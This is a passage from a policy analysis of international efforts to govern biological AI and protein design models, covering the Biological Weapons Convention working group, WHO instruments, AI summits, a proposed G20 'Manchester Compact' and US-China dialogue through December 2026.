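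Protein design makes inspection even harder because a design run produces a file that its owner can delete or keep in another country. Fermenters leave residues that a laboratory can analyse. Inspectors would learn more from DNA orders and laboratory work than from design runs, which is another reason to focus checks there.

### Four years in the working group

The 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven topics, including compliance and verification, scientific developments, national implementation and international cooperation. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

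CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record of the August meeting in Geneva, reports that negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report's text by the end of the session, either formally or in informal consultations. That percentage overstates their progress, because the approvals lapse if members reject the whole document, and the remaining text contains the oldest disputes.

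The hardest of these issues is trade. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what might contribute to a weapon. The outcome matters to protein design teams because the refusals can involve laboratory instruments and technology. Members also disagree about whether future verification measures could be legally binding, and about how far the new bodies should work by consensus.

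The part of the draft most useful for protein design is a permanent mechanism for reviewing science and technology. Experts would serve in a personal capacity, a review group would report to members every year, and temporary groups could study particular subjects. One temporary group could examine biological AI models and advise on which capabilities deserve attention. The mechanism would have no power over developers, but it would give governments a shared technical account, which they now lack. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel, so the experts would have to divide their time between AI and other subjects.

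A smaller dispute in August concerned the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct that Chinese and American universities helped to write. The United States proposed deleting the draft's reference to the guidelines. China had wanted members to "endorse" them and said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The guidelines are voluntary either way, but the dispute shows that even jointly written guidelines can become a point of rivalry.

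### The American proposal for AI-assisted verification

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead work to make countries comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, with the help of a new "AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Fluegel, who notes that Russia called the idea brilliant, urges the convention's members to treat the speech as a political opportunity, even though AI alone cannot solve the problem.

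The United States did little to follow up. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by an observer with 29 years at Biological Weapons Convention meetings, reports that the country published no plan and submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session. At a lunchtime event that month, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries complete their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve DNA synthesis screening. He mentioned verification only at the end and didn't connect it to AI.

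Governments could sensibly use a language model to help a small health ministry fill in its forms, or to compare a country's declarations with its scientists' publications. Detecting a secret programme is much harder because such programmes are rare. Suppose an AI system reviewed 20,000 laboratories, two of which hid weapons work. If it flagged both, along with 1% of the others, about 200 innocent laboratories would fall under suspicion. Inspectors could check that many if they had the right to visit, but the convention doesn't give them that right. Governments would also have to trust whoever trained the system and chose its data.

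The United States has been cautious since then. In August 2026, its delegation raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the verification text. The draft report proposes an open-ended working group on verification, where the United States could at least present a detailed plan.

### The December 2026 session

The working group failed to finish in December 2025, and the annual meeting of members that followed could not adopt an agenda because Russia blocked it. The group's tenth and last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to complete the report. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, warning that technology was outpacing institutions' capacity to govern it. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological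 weapons* (2026), Guterres also pointed out that the convention has no permanent body to assess scientific developments. Members will hold their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December.

If the group agrees on its recommendations, the 2027 review conference can adopt them. The group's chair wants the text to let that conference put them into effect at once, because the next conference is not due until 2032. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference fears that the whole process could collapse if the group fails to agree. According to CBW Events, some delegates already wonder whether a different forum might work better. Its reports describe the Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice because it could support investigations of alleged attacks, although it has no provisions on peaceful cooperation. Such a move would suit countries that mainly want investigations but disappoint those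 that joined the talks for access to technology.

### World Health Organization guidance and the pandemic agreement

In a 2022 global guidance framework for responsible life sciences research, the World Health Organization asks governments, funders, universities, publishers and scientists to consider misuse throughout a project, from the first proposal to publication. The framework covers computational work, so it applies to academic protein design models more directly than most AI laws do. But it is voluntary, and each country chooses its own methods. A ministry without rules could use it as a starting point, though two countries that follow it might still set different requirements for a joint project.

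WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. It will bind the countries that ratify it, but none can do so until negotiators finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) shows that the annex was still under negotiation on 18 September.

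The system would not affect most protein design, including the design of industrial enzymes. It could affect a team designing an antibody against a new influenza virus, which might have to register and accept terms before downloading sequences. Negotiators have disagreed about this requirement. Many developing countries want registration so that they can trace who profits from their data. Scientists who favour open databases fear that it would slow the response to an outbreak. Registration could also help biosecurity, because database operators who know who their users are can apply stricter checks to the few most hazardous datasets. Using one registration for both purposes would spare scientists a second application, but a country might then suspect that security checks were a pretext for withholding data or benefits.

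The agreement will not bind the United States, which left WHO in January 2026. An American company could still have to accept a foreign database's terms to use its sequences.

### AI summits and the United Nations

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that named biotechnology among the areas of particular concern. In a statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, identified a model's ability to give non-state actors meaningful help with biological weapons as a possible severe risk. They also agreed to work on thresholds for such risks.

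These texts address "frontier" AI, which in practice means the most capable general-purpose models. The Bletchley Declaration also mentions specialised models whose capabilities could cause comparable harm. A powerful protein design model might fit that description, but neither text created a procedure for deciding whether a model does. Later summits gave more attention to economic development and access to AI.

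The UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. It covers only non-military uses of AI, which include academic biology, and leaves state weapons programmes to the BWC. Participants in the two UN processes could easily overlook protein design if each group assumes the other is dealing with it. A joint briefing by the AI panel and the BWC's proposed science body would prevent that with little effort.

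### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the plan for a "Manchester Compact", under which governments would agree on four guardrails:

- people can control AI and intervene when it goes wrong;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
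- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The 30 November announcement does not mention biological models or say whether the compact would have legal force, which G20 declarations normally lack. The emphasis on self-improving systems suggests that Britain has the largest AI companies in mind. A university's protein design model could be relevant to the last guardrail, but negotiators could satisfy all four guardrails without discussing such models.

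One advantage of the G20 is that it includes most of the countries that lead in biological AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. If those standards defined biological risk by what a model can do rather than by its size or generality, they could cover the few hazardous academic models and exempt the rest.

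The table compares the main instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Does it bind anyone? | Does it reach academic biological models? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, its member states | Only through national law, and by purpose; no duty to assess a model |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Yes, all states | Indirectly, through laws against weapons and controls on related technology |
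| WHO guidance framework | No | Yes, as advice |
| WHO pandemic agreement | Yes, countries that ratify it; not yet in force | Only when a team uses covered pathogen data |
| AI summit statements | No | Possibly the most capable models |
| UN panel and dialogue on AI | No | They may discuss them |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed; probably not | Not mentioned |

### Cooperation between the United States and China

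American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, after a long gap, the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round. At a second summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two agreements, so both sides have publicly accepted them.

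The arrangement between the United States and China is limited so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026) finds that the leaders made no progress on regulating AI. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Officials did not say publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has said that the channel covers biological models, and a worrying result from a university laboratory might never reach the officials who run it.

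Unofficial talks have dealt with biology more directly. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western AI scientists agreed on "red lines", including one that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The Tianjin guidelines came from similar cooperation among biologists. Such meetings produce no binding rules, but they let specialists test wording that officials can later adopt.

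China and the United States both have good reason to stop misuse by third parties. An epidemic started by a terrorist group could kill people in Shanghai and Chicago, and neither government would gain from it. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* describes a September 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic documented, for the first time, cases of misuse that could support the development of a biological weapon.

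Cooperation against third parties also requires less trust than arms control. If a Chinese laboratory warns that a screening tool misses certain sequences, an American supplier can test the tool on those sequences, but it has no comparable way to check a promise that China has no weapons programme. Warnings about flawed safeguards are therefore a better first subject for the channel than declarations of peaceful intent.

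Rivalry between the United States and China is the main obstacle. NTI explains that if the United States tries to keep China out of advanced AI, Chinese leaders may also grow more suspicious of American intentions in biology and take precautions that look threatening to American officials. Former American officials told Chow that the talks offer valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little. Disputes about the origin of COVID-19 make any discussion of laboratory accidents sensitive, and American funding rules discourage the scientific contact that usually produces technical proposals.

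Lewis adds that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress, and recalls that in conventional arms talks China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Either side could try the same tactic when negotiating a computation threshold for biological models. A shared procedure for sending warnings avoids this problem because it does not limit anyone's research.

### A new global framework

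Supporters of a worldwide agreement argue that once a model's weights are public anywhere, rules that only some countries adopt cannot fully protect anyone. A global process would also give countries such as Kenya and Indonesia a say in rules that affect their scientists. They have mostly lacked that say when technical standards were drafted. Governments would not need a new treaty, because the 2027 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention could agree that the duty to prevent misuse includes DNA synthesis screening and an assessment of models with defined dangerous capabilities. Such an understanding would carry political weight without needing ratification.

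The need for consensus makes agreements between governments difficult. Lewis argues that each additional participant makes a meaningful agreement less likely and that the UN is the wrong place to begin. The BWC talks support that view. In August 2026, after 50 working days on substance, delegates were still discussing whether "biannually" in an earlier text meant twice a year or every two years. A detailed rule on AI models that took as long to negotiate would be out of date by the time it was agreed.

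Lewis also doubts that AI changes the danger much, because biological weapons are hard to deploy and may infect the attacker. This is a fair point about governments but less reassuring about individuals. The military drawbacks did not deter the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

### A small group of like-minded states

A few governments with similar laws could move faster. The Australia Group has kept common export lists for four decades without a treaty, and its members could add a shared test for screening tools or for the riskiest protein design models. They could accept each other's results, revise the test every year and let other countries join when ready. Such a group's rules would affect much of the market for DNA and laboratory equipment because many of the leading suppliers and buyers are based in member countries.

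A closed group would have much less force over models. Lewis, who favours small negotiations, concedes that an AI agreement without China has limited value. If a Chinese university published a model, the members' release rules would do little to restrict anyone willing to use it. A closed group could also deepen the dispute in Geneva, where many importing countries already see export controls as a way for a club of rich states to decide what others may have.

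Governments could choose the members of an agreement by their importance to the problem instead of their political alignment. The United States, China, the EU and Britain could agree on a narrow procedure for warnings and safety tests while keeping their separate export controls. They would achieve less on sensitive technology than close allies could, but cover far more of the protein design models.

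### Leaving coordination to scientists and industry

The case for relying on researchers and companies is that they understand the models, already work across borders, and can act quickly. Protein designers wrote their 2024 commitments in under five months, and the Microsoft-led group fixed a weakness in DNA screening software in about ten months of confidential work. Officials from rival governments would have struggled to do either. Scientists can also change a technical rule as soon as it proves mistaken, without reopening a treaty.

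Voluntary rules cannot compel suppliers or developers who refuse to take part, and companies have a financial interest in how strict the rules are. Only governments can investigate a suspicious customer, protect someone from prosecution for reporting a flaw, or exempt a safety warning from export controls.

Specialists disagree about how closely scientists should be involved in the negotiations. Lewis warns that admitting companies as equals of states would turn negotiations into seminars. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that outside organisations can explain technical matters to delegations with few staff. CBW Events gives this some support, reporting that when the August session split into parallel groups, several small delegations said they could not follow them all, and some had only one person available most of the time. Outside experts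 could prepare options and test methods for such delegations while governments still made the decisions, which would also meet Lewis's objection.
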